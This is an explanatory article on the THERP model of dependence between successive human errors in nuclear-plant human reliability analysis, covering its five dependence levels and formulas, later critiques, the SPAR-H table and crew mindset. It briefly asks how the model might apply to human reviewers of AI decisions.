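# Dependence levels between successive human actions: the THERP scheme, its critics, and its use for people who review AI decisions

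## Why one human error can make the next more likely

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. It developed in the nuclear power industry as part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers identify the ways a plant could come to harm and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Pumps and valves have failure rates, and so, more roughly, do the people who operate, test and repair them. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) cites industry data attributing 51% of 180 significant nuclear plant events in 1983 and 1984 to human performance problems of some kind.

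Many important errors happen long before any emergency. A mechanic leaves a valve shut after a repair, or a technician miscalibrates an instrument, and nobody notices until the plant needs the equipment. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that had a serious accident in March 1979, standby pumps were unavailable when the reactor needed cooling water because staff had taken them out of service. Designers protect against such errors with backups, such as a spare pump or a second person who checks the first person's work. But two safeguards offer much less protection than they appear to if whatever defeats one tends to defeat the other. Analysts call this problem dependence, and the most widely copied way of quantifying it comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

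THERP came from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. A. D. Swain and H. E. Guttmann, both experimental psychologists, had done the human reliability work for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The study printed only summaries of that work, so readers had trouble seeing where the human error figures came from. W. E. Vesely of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a handbook. Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave the NRC a draft for public comment, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Sandia's final edition followed under the same title in 1983. The definitions and worked cases below come from the 1980 draft, where dependence is Chapter 7 (Chapter 10 in the final edition).

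The two men were frank about how much of it rested on their own judgement. They described the field as barely out of its infancy and passed on a comparison by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who likened such a book to a surgery manual for a ship's captain. The captain can do quite a bit with the manual, but some jobs still need a surgeon.

### Basic, conditional and joint error probabilities

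A human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a given human action fails. Where records exist, it is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. Swain and Guttmann distinguish three versions.

The basic HEP, written p, is the probability that an action fails when nothing from an earlier action affects it. This is straightforward for the first task in a series but partly conjecture for later ones, because the analyst has to imagine how often the person would fail without the earlier tasks. The conditional HEP is the probability that an action fails given that the preceding one failed, though Swain and Guttmann also use the term for the probability of failure after a success. The joint HEP is the probability that all the actions in a group fail, and it is usually the number the risk assessment needs. For two actions, it is the probability that the first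 fails multiplied by the conditional HEP of the second.

The conditional HEP can greatly change the joint HEP. Suppose an operator has to open two adjacent valves and forgets each of them once in 100 times. If forgetting one has no effect on whether he forgets the other, he forgets both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if he thinks of the pair as a single item, forgetting one means forgetting both. The conditional HEP is then 1, and the joint HEP is 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 100. This is 100 times higher, even though he still forgets each valve only once in 100 times.

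Swain and Guttmann give an example from a real reactor. Its written procedure for one stage of the response to a loss of coolant tells the operator to open valves MOV-860A and B in a single step. The operator typically reaches for both switches and works them as a unit, so if he forgets one, he will almost certainly forget the other.

How the plant uses the valves determines whether dependence does harm. If either valve alone is enough, moving from independence to complete dependence raises the chance of losing the function from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the plant needs both valves open, the same change lowers the chance of failure from about 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, because the operator's lapses now happen on the same occasions. Dependence is therefore harmful mainly for backups, such as a second person checking the first.

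Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates two dissimilar gauges, one after the other, with a basic HEP of 0.05 for each. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is the first multiplied by 0.05.

| Dependence between the gauges | Second fails, given that the first failed | Second fails, given that the first succeeded | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
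| Intermediate (one possible case) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The second gauge's overall error rate is nearly the same in all three rows, at 5% in the top and bottom rows and 4.8% in the middle one. This rate is the share of all trials in which the action fails, whatever happened before it. The chance of both gauges being wrong varies by a factor of 20, but a maintenance log would show this only if it recorded the two outcomes together, not just how often each gauge was wrong.

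The overall error rate on the second gauge matches the basic HEP here only because success on the first gauge makes success on the second more likely, which offsets the higher error rate after a failure. Without that offset, the overall rate would exceed the basic HEP. If the technician failed on the second gauge 20% of the time after an error and still 5% of the time after a success, the overall rate would be 5.75%, against a basic HEP of 5%.

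### Positive and negative dependence

The valves and the gauges are cases of positive dependence, in which failure on one action makes failure on the next more likely. Negative dependence means that failure on one action makes failure on the next less likely, as when someone who has just botched a job takes extra care over the next one, or that success makes failure more likely, as when someone who has just done well becomes overconfident and slips. It can also arise between two people, such as rivals.

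Swain and Guttmann model only positive dependence. They argue that negative dependence is relatively rare because people in a nuclear plant normally cooperate, but they offer no counts in support. Their own list of ways in which one task affects another is somewhat at odds with this choice, since its first case is a failure that sets off an audible signal and so leads to more careful work on the next task. Still, the simplification is cautious for backups, because an analyst who ignores the extra care people take after a mistake will overstate the chance that both actions fail. Other reliability engineers make the same simplification, including Vatn (2021), who covers only positive dependence between failures in *TPK4120*, the lecture summary for a Norwegian university course.

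### Direct and common-cause dependence

Swain and Guttmann recognise two reasons why errors can occur together. In direct dependence, the outcome of the first task changes the conditions for the second. For example, a mistake may make the operator so anxious that he fumbles the next step, or it may make the next step harder. In common-cause dependence, a shared factor affects both tasks, even if neither affects the other. This factor may be the operator's skill, emotional state or expectations, or the stress of the situation.

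The common-cause route is easy to underrate, because each task can look entirely innocent of the other. R. G. Easterling, a Sandia statistician, wrote out the arithmetic in an appendix to the 1980 chapter. Let A and B be failures on two tasks, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the conditions under which people might perform them, such as a skilled or an unskilled operator. Then

P(A and B) = Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(A | Cᵢ) × P(B | A, Cᵢ).

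The formula takes the chance of a double failure under each condition and averages these chances, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The last factor includes any direct effect of A on B, and the averaging accounts for the common cause.

Suppose the operator in the two-valve example forgets each valve with probability 0.005 on nine days in ten and 0.055 on the tenth, when he is short of sleep. His average is still 1 in 100 for each valve. Suppose too that on any given day, forgetting one valve has no effect on whether he forgets the other. The chance that he forgets both is then 0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.055², or about 3.3 in 10,000, which is more than three times the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the averages. The first lapse doesn't cause the second, but it is a sign that he may be short of sleep, which would make the second more likely.

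Swain and Guttmann distinguish direct from common-cause dependence, but they don't use the distinction in practice. If a pipe carrying something caustic breaks and the liquid eats through the pipe beside it, the first failure plainly causes the second. Human errors are seldom linked so directly. An error on one task mostly affects the next through the person's reaction to it, which becomes a state of mind that affects everything they do, much as stress would. In that sense, Swain and Guttmann argue, nearly all human dependence is common cause. They therefore ask the analyst to identify the performance shaping factors (conditions such as stress, training and control layout that make errors more or less likely) and to make one assessment of how dependent the two tasks are.

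Not everyone who uses their model accepts this. In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) describe a system, developed with Idaho National Laboratory, for classifying human errors in nuclear plant event reports. They hold that dependence arises largely in the operator's mind, and that an earlier task the operator doesn't know about generally cannot affect a later one. If two errors both stem from poor work processes, for example, but are otherwise unrelated, their scheme records a shared performance shaping factor and no dependence.

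This disagreement is partly about wording, but it can also affect the numbers. The narrower definition is harmless if the analyst gives both actions the error probability for the bad conditions. It leads to a mistake if the analyst gives both actions an average probability and then multiplies, because the calculation then ignores that a tired operator is more likely to get both actions wrong.

### Measurement, judgement and the five levels

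Whatever causes the dependence, the analyst needs a conditional HEP and should preferably measure it. If people have performed both tasks many times under the relevant conditions, the analyst can count how often the second fails after the first has failed, and how often it fails after the first has succeeded. Swain and Guttmann say more than once that such data should replace their model where available. Usually the data don't exist. An analyst may find figures for how accurately one person does a job but none for how accurately a colleague checks it.

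Swain and Guttmann's next method is direct judgement, which means thinking through the particular tasks and estimating the conditional probability outright. They say they often worked this way themselves, and give an example from the Reactor Safety Study. A technician checks the calibration of three setpoints, the readings at which plant instruments trigger some action. They put the chance that he sets up his test equipment wrongly at 1 in 100. If he does, the first setpoint will appear to be off, so he will miscalibrate it. The second will then appear to be off too. They judged that nine times in ten this would make him suspicious enough to recheck his equipment and find the mistake. Otherwise he would miscalibrate the second setpoint and certainly the third as well. The joint HEP for all three setpoints is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, at 1 in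 100 each, it would be 1 in a million.

They also worked out a finer version, in which half of the faulty setups throw the readings off by a large amount. A competent technician would probably notice that at the first setpoint, so the total falls to about 1 in 2,000. Nobody measured the nine-in-ten figure. The advantage of the exercise is that each number is tied to a specific question about what the technician would see and do, so a colleague who disagrees can say which number they dispute.

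The five-level model is for the many cases in which the analyst has neither data nor a trusted judgement of this kind. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing between judgement and the model by which estimate the analyst has more confidence in, so judgement need not come first. For the technician, they had more confidence in their own judgement.

The levels are steps along a continuum from zero to complete dependence. Zero dependence means the outcome of one action has no bearing on the next. It is unusual among human actions, although analysts assume it when the connection is too slight to matter. Complete dependence means failure on the first action makes failure on the second certain. This is unusual between two people and more common between two actions by the same person, as with the paired valve switches. Low dependence is clearly more than zero but not much more. High dependence means performance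 on one task very substantially affects performance on the next, and moderate dependence is for cases that neither low nor high seems to fit. Each level has a formula that turns a basic HEP into a conditional one.

Whaley and colleagues describe THERP's dependence model as widely used, both on its own and as the basis for the dependence models in two later methods, ASEP and SPAR-H. Swain wrote ASEP in 1987 as a simpler variant of THERP for people who are not HRA specialists, and SPAR-H dates from 2005. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, still count THERP among the most widely used HRA methods and note that analysts have applied its dependence equations unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann had offered their models as hypotheses and hoped that others would test them rigorously.

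People now also back up automated safeguards, the software that blocks or flags harmful AI outputs or actions before they take effect. Reviewers check an output or action, and approvers are reviewers who must consent before it can go ahead. When one of them misses something harmful, how much more likely is the next to miss it too, and can the five dependence levels devised for nuclear plant workers give a usable estimate?

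## The five levels and their conditional-probability formulas

Each dependence level has two formulas, one for the second action's conditional HEP after the first has failed and one for its probability of success after the first has succeeded. Both use the second action's basic HEP, p. In the table, q stands for 1 − p.

| Level | Degree of dependence, a | Second fails, given that the first failed | Second succeeds, given that the first succeeded |
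|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ZD) | 0 | p | q |
| Low (LD) | 1/20 | (1 + 19p)/20 | (1 + 19q)/20 |
| Moderate (MD) | 1/7 | (1 + 6p)/7 | (1 + 6q)/7 |
| High (HD) | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 | (1 + q)/2 |
| Complete (CD) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas come from Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft, and Yang and Park quote the same failure formulas from the final edition of 1983.

When errors are rare, dependence makes a large difference after a failure and almost none after a success. For example, the draft's general-purpose basic HEP for leaving out a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003. Under low dependence, the conditional HEP after a failure is (1 + 19 × 0.003)/20, or about 0.053, so an error that would normally happen 3 times in 1,000 happens about once in 20. After a success, the second action succeeds with probability (1 + 19 × 0.997)/20 = 0.99715, so it fails with probability 0.00285, only slightly less than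 0.003.

### What the degree of dependence means

All five failure formulas are versions of one:

conditional HEP = a + (1 − a)p.

Yang and Park write the formulas this way, using a weight, a, to move the result from p towards 1. The success formulas have the same form, with q in place of p.

The formula also describes a process in which the second action sometimes copies the outcome of the first. This happens with probability a. Otherwise, the second action is independent of the first and fails with probability p. After a first failure, the second action therefore fails with probability a + (1 − a)p. The numbers in the table come from the value of a at each level. Under low dependence, a is 1/20, which gives (1 + 19p)/20. It is 1/7 under moderate dependence and 1/2 under high dependence.

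After a success, the second action can fail only if it doesn't copy the first and then goes wrong by itself, which has probability (1 − a)p. Subtracting this from the conditional HEP leaves a, so the degree of dependence is the second action's failure rate after a failure minus its failure rate after a success. In the intermediate case of the technician with two gauges, those rates were 0.20 and 0.04, so a was 0.16, slightly above moderate dependence.

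The formula can apply even when the second action does not copy the first. The operator who forgets valves more often when short of sleep does not repeat his first lapse, but he forgets each valve once in 100 times and both valves 3.3 times in 10,000. His conditional HEP is therefore about 0.033 and a is about 0.023, less than half the value for low dependence. Any pair of failure rates for the second action fits the formula for some a and some p, as long as the rate after a failure is at least as high as the rate after a success. For two actions, the form of the formula therefore assumes very little beyond positive dependence. The strong assumptions are that five values of a are enough and that p is the error probability an analyst would estimate for the second task on its own.

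### Results for small error probabilities

The next table gives the conditional and joint HEPs for two actions with the same basic HEP.

| Level | p = 0.1: conditional | p = 0.1: joint | p = 0.01: conditional | p = 0.01: joint | p = 0.001: conditional | p = 0.001: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| LD | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.060 | 0.00060 | 0.051 | 0.000051 |
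| MD | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 0.151 | 0.0015 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| HD | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.505 | 0.0051 | 0.501 | 0.00050 |
| CD | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |

As p shrinks, the conditional HEP approaches a, which is 0.05 for low dependence, 0.14 for moderate and 0.5 for high. Swain and Guttmann intended this, and they suggest that analysts use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 whenever p is 0.01 or less.

The choice of level matters far more than the second action's basic HEP, p. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 under low dependence lowers the conditional HEP only from 0.060 to 0.051, while moving from low to high dependence at either value of p raises the conditional HEP eight- to tenfold. An analyst's time is therefore better spent on choosing the level than on refining p.

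Suppose two people each have a basic HEP of 0.01, and the dependence between them is high. Training that makes the second person ten times more reliable lowers the joint HEP by less than 1%, from 0.00505 to 0.005005. The same improvement in the first person lowers it tenfold. If the first person is already as reliable as can be expected, the only effective way to lower the joint HEP is to reduce the dependence.

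None of this applies to tasks that must all succeed, such as opening two valves that the plant needs together. With two such tasks, even complete dependence only halves the chance of failure.

### How Swain and Guttmann chose the values

The formulas for zero and complete dependence follow from their definitions. For the three levels between them, Swain and Guttmann tried several ways of dividing the range and kept the one with the most believable results for nuclear plant work.

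Swain and Guttmann first considered a logarithmic scale, which divides the range into equal ratios. The conditional HEP is then p^(3/4) for low dependence, p^(1/2) for moderate and p^(1/4) for high. With p at 0.003, low dependence gives a conditional HEP of 0.013 and a joint HEP of about 4 in 100,000. They thought this unrealistically low, and expected the scale to make analysts underestimate human error whenever p was small.

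Another option was to divide the distance from p to 1 into quarters, which for small p gives three conditional HEPs near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The objection was that the first step was too large. At p = 0.01, moving from zero to low dependence would multiply the joint HEP by about 26, although low dependence is supposed to mean "not much more than zero". With THERP's final values, the same step multiplies it by about 6.

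They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from p to 1. The moderate formula uses one-seventh, or 14.3%, presumably because it makes a tidier expression. They had no measurements to support these figures, called them "interim values", and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Yang and Park say that the values lack a documented technical basis. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the draft does document the reasoning.

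Part of that reasoning has little to do with dependence. Swain and Guttmann distrusted very small error probabilities, and they liked that low dependence makes the most difference when p is tiny. Two independent actions at 0.003 each would both fail 9 times in a million, which they considered too low to believe for most human work. Low dependence raises this to about 1.6 in 10,000. The level therefore serves partly as insurance against error estimates that are too low and interactions the analyst didn't foresee. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the meaning of the 5% less clear. If someone measured two tasks and found a to be 0.01, that would be evidence against low dependence as a description of those tasks, but not against using it as insurance.

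THERP has no level between high and complete dependence because adding one would hardly change the joint HEP. Going from high to complete dependence can at most double the joint HEP, and a level halfway between them, with a at 0.75, would raise it by half. The step from zero to low dependence at p = 0.001 multiplies it by 51. Factors below two mattered little in this kind of work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), the appendix to the Reactor Safety Study that includes its human reliability analysis, accepted results accurate to about a factor of ten. Even the existing levels are rather closely spaced by that standard, since moving from low to complete dependence raises the joint HEP by only a factor of 20 for small p.

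### The earlier geometric-mean model

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) had its own rule for what it called the coupling of human actions, with no low level. For moderate dependence, it took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the joint HEPs under zero and complete dependence. For high dependence, it took the geometric mean of the joint HEPs under moderate and complete dependence.

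With both basic HEPs at 0.01, the joint HEP is 0.0001 under zero dependence and 0.01 under complete dependence. Taking the geometric mean of these two values gives 0.0010 for moderate dependence, and taking the geometric mean of 0.0010 and 0.01 gives 0.0032 for high dependence. The THERP formulas give 0.0015 for moderate dependence and 0.0051 for high dependence, both about one and a half times as large.

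The older rule amounts to a conditional HEP of √p for moderate dependence and p^(1/4) for high dependence. The logarithmic scale that Swain and Guttmann rejected uses the same powers, so their objection to it also applied to their own earlier work.

In his appendix to the 1980 chapter, Easterling takes another approach and suggests asking how much a first failure multiplies the odds of a second, where the odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. His example for a fairly strong direct effect is a factor of 100. The table compares the conditional HEPs under the different rules.

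| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, moderate | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| WASH-1400, high | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.178 |
| THERP, high | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Easterling, odds multiplied by 100 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 |

Swain and Guttmann describe their newer model as somewhat more conservative than the WASH-1400 rule, meaning that it gives higher failure estimates. This is true for most tasks in a nuclear plant, but not for error-prone ones. Above a basic HEP of about 0.03, the WASH-1400 rule gives the higher estimate for moderate dependence, and above about 0.09 it does so for high dependence too.

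Easterling's strong effect and THERP's high dependence give almost the same probability at p = 0.01, but they differ by a factor of more than five at p = 0.001. This is because multiplying the odds preserves much of the advantage of a very reliable second action, while the THERP formula eliminates it. An analyst who compared the two methods only at 0.01 would wrongly conclude that the choice made no difference. Swain and Guttmann preferred their own formula, arguing that it guards against optimism, but they had no data on people with very low basic HEPs to show which formula is right.

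### Herberger and Boring's objection

In *Human Failure Event Dependence*, Herberger and Boring (2016) make the more basic complaint that the THERP formulas can break the laws of probability. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The probability that the second action fails, given that the first failed, therefore cannot exceed the second action's overall error rate divided by the first's. If the second action fails less often than the first, this limit is below 1, so complete dependence, which sets the conditional HEP to 1, is impossible.

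Suppose the first action fails in 10% of trials and the second in 1%. In 1,000 trials, the first fails 100 times and the second 10 times. Even if all 10 of the second action's failures occur in trials where the first also fails, the conditional HEP is only 10/100, or 0.1. Putting 0.01 into the THERP formulas gives 0.151 for moderate dependence and 0.505 for high dependence. These values would require about 15 and 50 double failures, more than the second action's 10 total failures.

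Herberger and Boring's example supports the same point but contains a slip. They take one event with a probability of 0.7 (the plant is running) and another with a probability of 0.04 (a safety system is triggered while it runs), neither of which is a human error. The conditional probability of the second event given the first can be at most 0.04/0.7, or 0.057. They contrast this with a THERP range of 0.028 to 0.7, but those figures are joint probabilities, because their version of the formulas also multiplies by the probability of the first event. THERP's conditional probabilities run from 0.04 to 1. The formulas still fail after this correction, since even low dependence gives 0.088, which is above the maximum.

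They also offer a proof that the formulas agree with Bayes' law only when the two events are equally likely. Bayes' law connects the probability of B given A with the probability of A given B. This proof contains the same slip, but its conclusion holds without it. If f is the first action's failure probability, the probability that both actions fail is f[a + (1 − a)p] when calculated from the first action's failure. Calculated from the second's, it is p[a + (1 − a)f], assuming the same formula applies in reverse. The two results are equal only if af = ap, which means f must equal p unless a is zero.

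The proof is weakest at that last condition, because Swain and Guttmann never claim that the formula works backwards. It runs from the earlier action to the later one, and they note that the order matters. Under high dependence, a task with a basic HEP of 0.01 followed by one with 0.001 gives a joint HEP of about 0.005. In the reverse order, the same two tasks give 0.0005. For completely dependent actions that people might perform in either order, the draft's rule is to average their HEPs.

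### Basic HEP and overall error rate

The ceiling on the conditional HEP needs a different reply, based on the definition of p. The basic HEP describes a task in isolation, but Herberger and Boring treat it as the overall error rate, which can differ from the basic HEP when there is dependence.

In the copying model, the second action takes over the first one's outcome on a fraction a of occasions and otherwise fails with probability p. Its overall error rate is therefore

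r = af + (1 − a)p.

This average always lies between 0 and 1, and the process behind it can be simulated with dice, so its probabilities cannot contradict one another. The THERP formulas are therefore consistent for every combination of f, p and a, provided that p is the basic HEP.

If we accept this reply, the second action becomes more likely to fail overall. An example is the earlier pair with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, where 0.01 is now the second action's basic HEP.

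| Level | Conditional HEP | Joint HEP | Second action's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| LD | 0.060 | 0.0060 | 0.0145 |
| MD | 0.151 | 0.0151 | 0.0229 |
| HD | 0.505 | 0.0505 | 0.055 |
| CD | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the first action fails in 100 of 1,000 trials, and a person working alone would fail at the second in 1% of trials, high dependence raises the second action's failure rate to 5.5%. The second action fails about 50 times after the first action's 100 failures and 4 or 5 times after its 900 successes.

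Sometimes this is to be expected, since a careful person who works from a careless colleague's notes will inherit some of the carelessness. The overall failure rate can also fall. If the first action fails only once in 1,000 times and the second has a basic HEP of 0.01, high dependence lowers the second action's overall rate to 0.0055, because its outcome now depends partly on a more reliable action. An analyst who chooses high dependence is committed to these changes in the overall rate, and may not have noticed them.

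The trouble starts when the 0.01 comes from records. A maintenance log that shows errors in 1% of all jobs gives an overall error rate, with any effect of earlier tasks already in it. Putting this number into the formula as p counts the dependence twice. The correct conditional HEP follows from the equation for r:

conditional HEP = r + a(1 − f).

For r = 0.01 and f = 0.1, low dependence implies a basic HEP of about 0.005 and gives a = 0.055, slightly less than the 0.060 that comes from treating 0.01 as the basic HEP. Moderate and high dependence are impossible here because they imply a negative basic HEP. In general, a cannot exceed r/f, which is 0.1 in this case. An analyst therefore cannot hold both that the second action fails 1% of the time and that its dependence on the first is high.

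Swain and Guttmann say that the basic HEPs in a dependence problem are usually equal or differ by a factor of less than three, although they consider the equations valid for larger differences. When f and p are equal, the overall rate equals the basic HEP and the problem disappears, but the difference doesn't have to be large for it to return. If the first action's overall error rate is more than twice the second's, a must be below one-half, which rules out high dependence. This test takes one division and is worth doing whenever the numbers come from observation and the second action is more reliable than the first.

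Herberger and Boring accept that the formulas have been useful for decades, but they expect serious difficulties when analysts apply large amounts of data to their models or simulate events dynamically. The distinction between the two rates explains why, since observed errors come from people working in sequence, not in isolation. In their simulator study, Yang and Park assumed that every action already carried some effect from earlier ones, so they couldn't estimate a basic HEP from the data and used the standard SPAR-H value of 0.001 instead. Herberger and Boring prefer to drop the basic HEP and measure positive dependence between the second action's unconditional probability and the ceiling.

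### Degree of dependence as a correlation

When both actions have the same failure probability, a has one more meaning, which makes it easier to compare with statistics from other fields. Score each action 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. If both fail with probability p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance is the joint HEP minus the product of the two rates:

p[a + (1 − a)p] − p² = ap(1 − p).

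The correlation between the two scores is their covariance divided by the variance, which equals a. Low, moderate and high dependence therefore correspond to correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5.

A correlation that most researchers would dismiss as negligible can therefore seriously weaken a backup. If each person has a 0.001 probability of error, a correlation of 0.05 between their errors makes a double failure 51 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent.

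When the two actions have different failure rates, the correlation no longer equals a. In the example above, with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, high dependence produces a correlation of about 0.66. The second action's failure rate is still exactly 0.5 higher after a failure than after a success, so that difference is safer to estimate than the correlation in such cases.

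## How an analyst chooses the level for two actions

The formulas are easy to apply once an analyst has a level, but choosing the level takes judgement. When both basic HEPs are 0.01, an error of one level changes the joint HEP by a factor of between two and six. Swain and Guttmann say that no set rules exist for distinguishing low, moderate and high dependence. They offer six guidelines and a collection of examples instead.

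### The THERP guidelines

The analyst starts by asking how failure or success on the immediately preceding task would affect the current one. This effect can change along a series of tasks, so the analyst needs to assess each pair separately.

Dependence increases as two actions get closer together in space and time. An analyst assigns a higher level when two switches are side by side, or when the operator uses them at about the same time, than when they are at opposite ends of the control room. When different people perform the actions, dependence increases with their similarity in status, training and responsibility, and in social and psychological respects that the guidelines do not specify.

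Dependence also increases with what Swain and Guttmann call functional relatedness, which they often treat as the central consideration. It concerns how the operator sees the equipment, which comes from training, experience and the layout of the written procedures. Relatedness is highest when the operator treats two items as a single unit. Operators usually see a small group of hand valves this way if the procedure covers them in one step, unless some should be open and others closed. The temperature and pressure gauges for the reactor vessel are obviously related, yet an operator who checks one won't necessarily check the other. Swain and Guttmann regret that they can't give detailed guidance on this. An analyst has to learn how the operators think about the panel, which a plant diagram won't show.

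The level also depends on whether the error is one of omission (forgetting a task) or commission (doing it wrongly). For the paired valve switches, dependence for omission is complete. If both switches turn clockwise to open their valves, dependence for commission is normally complete too. But if one turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise, complete dependence probably doesn't fit, and the analyst needs another way to estimate the chance of a wrong turn.

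An analyst who is unsure which of two levels applies should take the higher one, though Swain and Guttmann point out that this is cautious only for backups. For two valves that the plant needs together, the lower level is the cautious choice.

The last guideline applies after the calculation. If the joint HEP is very low, the analyst should reconsider the level. Swain and Guttmann set one threshold for a person who checks someone else's work and another for a person who performs two related tasks. Neither threshold is a minimum value for the joint HEP.

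### Examples of each level

Zero dependence suits an operator who glances at several separate instruments during a routine scan of the control room. If the chance of misreading one is 0.003, Swain and Guttmann use 0.003 for the next as well. If two meters sit side by side, their pointers line up in normal conditions, and the operator has instructions to read them together, Swain and Guttmann would probably assume complete dependence, or at least high dependence. They usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure if the operator has started the task and is using the instructions.

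Low dependence suits weak links between two actions, and also tasks that nobody has analysed in detail. High dependence suits strong links for which complete dependence would be too pessimistic. Moderate dependence has no example of its own.

Complete dependence is common for omissions, because an operator who forgets to start a task omits every step in it. Leaving out one step doesn't imply that the operator forgot the whole task, since an operator can start a task and still miss a step.

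Swain and Guttmann's fullest example is of a man who has to file an income tax return. The dependence level varies with who does the work, how they do it, and which error the analyst is interested in.

| Second piece of work | Error of interest | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A tax firm prepares the return from his records | A wrong but believable expense in the records | Complete |
| He and the firm each prepare a return separately | Arithmetic or interpretation | Zero |
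| He checks his sums at once, adding each column in the same direction | Arithmetic | High |
| He checks his sums at once, adding each column in the opposite direction | Arithmetic | Low |
| He redoes the return a day later without looking at the first version | Arithmetic | Zero |
| He redoes the return a day later without looking at the first version | Reading of an ambiguous instruction | High or complete |

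Adding the columns in the opposite direction doesn't reduce dependence to zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and could misread it again. The second row is more doubtful than the others, since an ambiguous instruction might mislead the firm too.

The last two rows have the same person, tasks and time gap, but their levels are at opposite ends of the scale. After a day he has forgotten the sums, while the wording that misled him is still on the form. An analyst who gives a pair of actions one level without saying which error it covers could therefore be badly wrong about some errors.

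### The SPAR-H table

The guidelines give the direction in which each factor moves the level, but not the size of the change. Two analysts could agree that the people are similar and the tasks far apart in time, and still choose different levels. SPAR-H replaces this weighing with a table. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains that the method takes four factors from THERP: whether the same person or crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same location, and whether additional cues appear before the second. An additional cue is new information, such as an alarm, that might make the crew think again.

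The SPAR-H manual of 2005 lists all sixteen combinations, which reduce to eight rows.

| Crew | Time | Location | Additional cues | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Yes or no | Complete |
| Same | Close | Different | Yes or no | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | No | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | Yes | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | No | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | Yes | Low |
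| Different | Close | Same or different | Yes or no | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Same or different | Yes or no | Low |

No combination in the table gives zero dependence. Under the manual, the analyst first decides whether an earlier diagnosis or action influences the one in question, and skips the calculation if it doesn't. An analyst who goes straight to the table will find at least low dependence between any two actions, even if different crews perform them far apart in time and place.

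The table is quick to use and two analysts can easily compare their answers, but it has no column for functional relatedness or for the kind of error, so an analyst can't use it to separate the man's arithmetic from his reading of the tax form. Cues change the level only when the same crew performs both actions at times that aren't close. If an alarm sounds between two actions that a crew performs a minute apart in the control room, the table still gives complete dependence.

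### The crew's mindset

Whaley and Kelly, then both at Idaho National Laboratory, wrote their guidance because SPAR-H users kept asking about dependence and seemed to them to be applying it too often. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) had already given the NRC's own risk analysts much the same advice. The advice concerns human failure events, which are failed human actions as they appear in a plant's risk model. A typical event, such as failing to restore cooling in time, covers several tasks.

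On this account, two human failure events are dependent when the crew misunderstands the situation and the misunderstanding lasts from the first to the second. Whaley and Kelly quote an earlier HRA text by Spurgin, who says actions are cognitively connected when the crew diagnoses the need for them from the same plant indications or when a procedure links them. A crew that misreads those indications is likely to get all the resulting actions wrong.

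The supporting psychology comes from research on memory and on how people make sense of events. People begin with a view of what is going on, called a frame, and fit new information into it. When something fits badly, they may question either the frame or the information. A crew with the wrong frame can therefore keep it for a long time, either because nothing contradicts it or because the crew explains the contradictions away. People can also hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, and changed cues or interruptions can dislodge them. Whaley and Kelly suggest that even a restroom break might give someone a fresh look at the problem.

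The four factors in the table therefore create dependence only if there is a mindset to carry over from one action to the next. Using the same crew gives a mindset the chance to develop, and a long gap gives people time to forget it. Moving to another location may interrupt it, and new cues may correct it. Whaley and Kelly want the analyst to begin with a "compelling reason" for dependence, such as missing or misleading feedback, hidden symptoms, or an accident that looks like a familiar and harmless event. In a familiar situation with good procedures, they see no such reason, even if the same person performs both actions close together.

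A different crew and a long delay don't guarantee independence, because a belief that the whole organisation shares can outlast a shift change. New information doesn't reduce dependence if the crew dismisses it.

The instruments may even mislead the control room if a fire damages their cables. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for power companies, covered this case in their 2012 *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*. Under the guidelines, analysts establish whether the cables for the relevant cues are protected, and record the crew's earlier errors and successes for each human failure event. An analyst who wants to lower the dependence level because of an alarm needs both pieces of information, since the alarm has to work and the crew has to have some reason to believe it.

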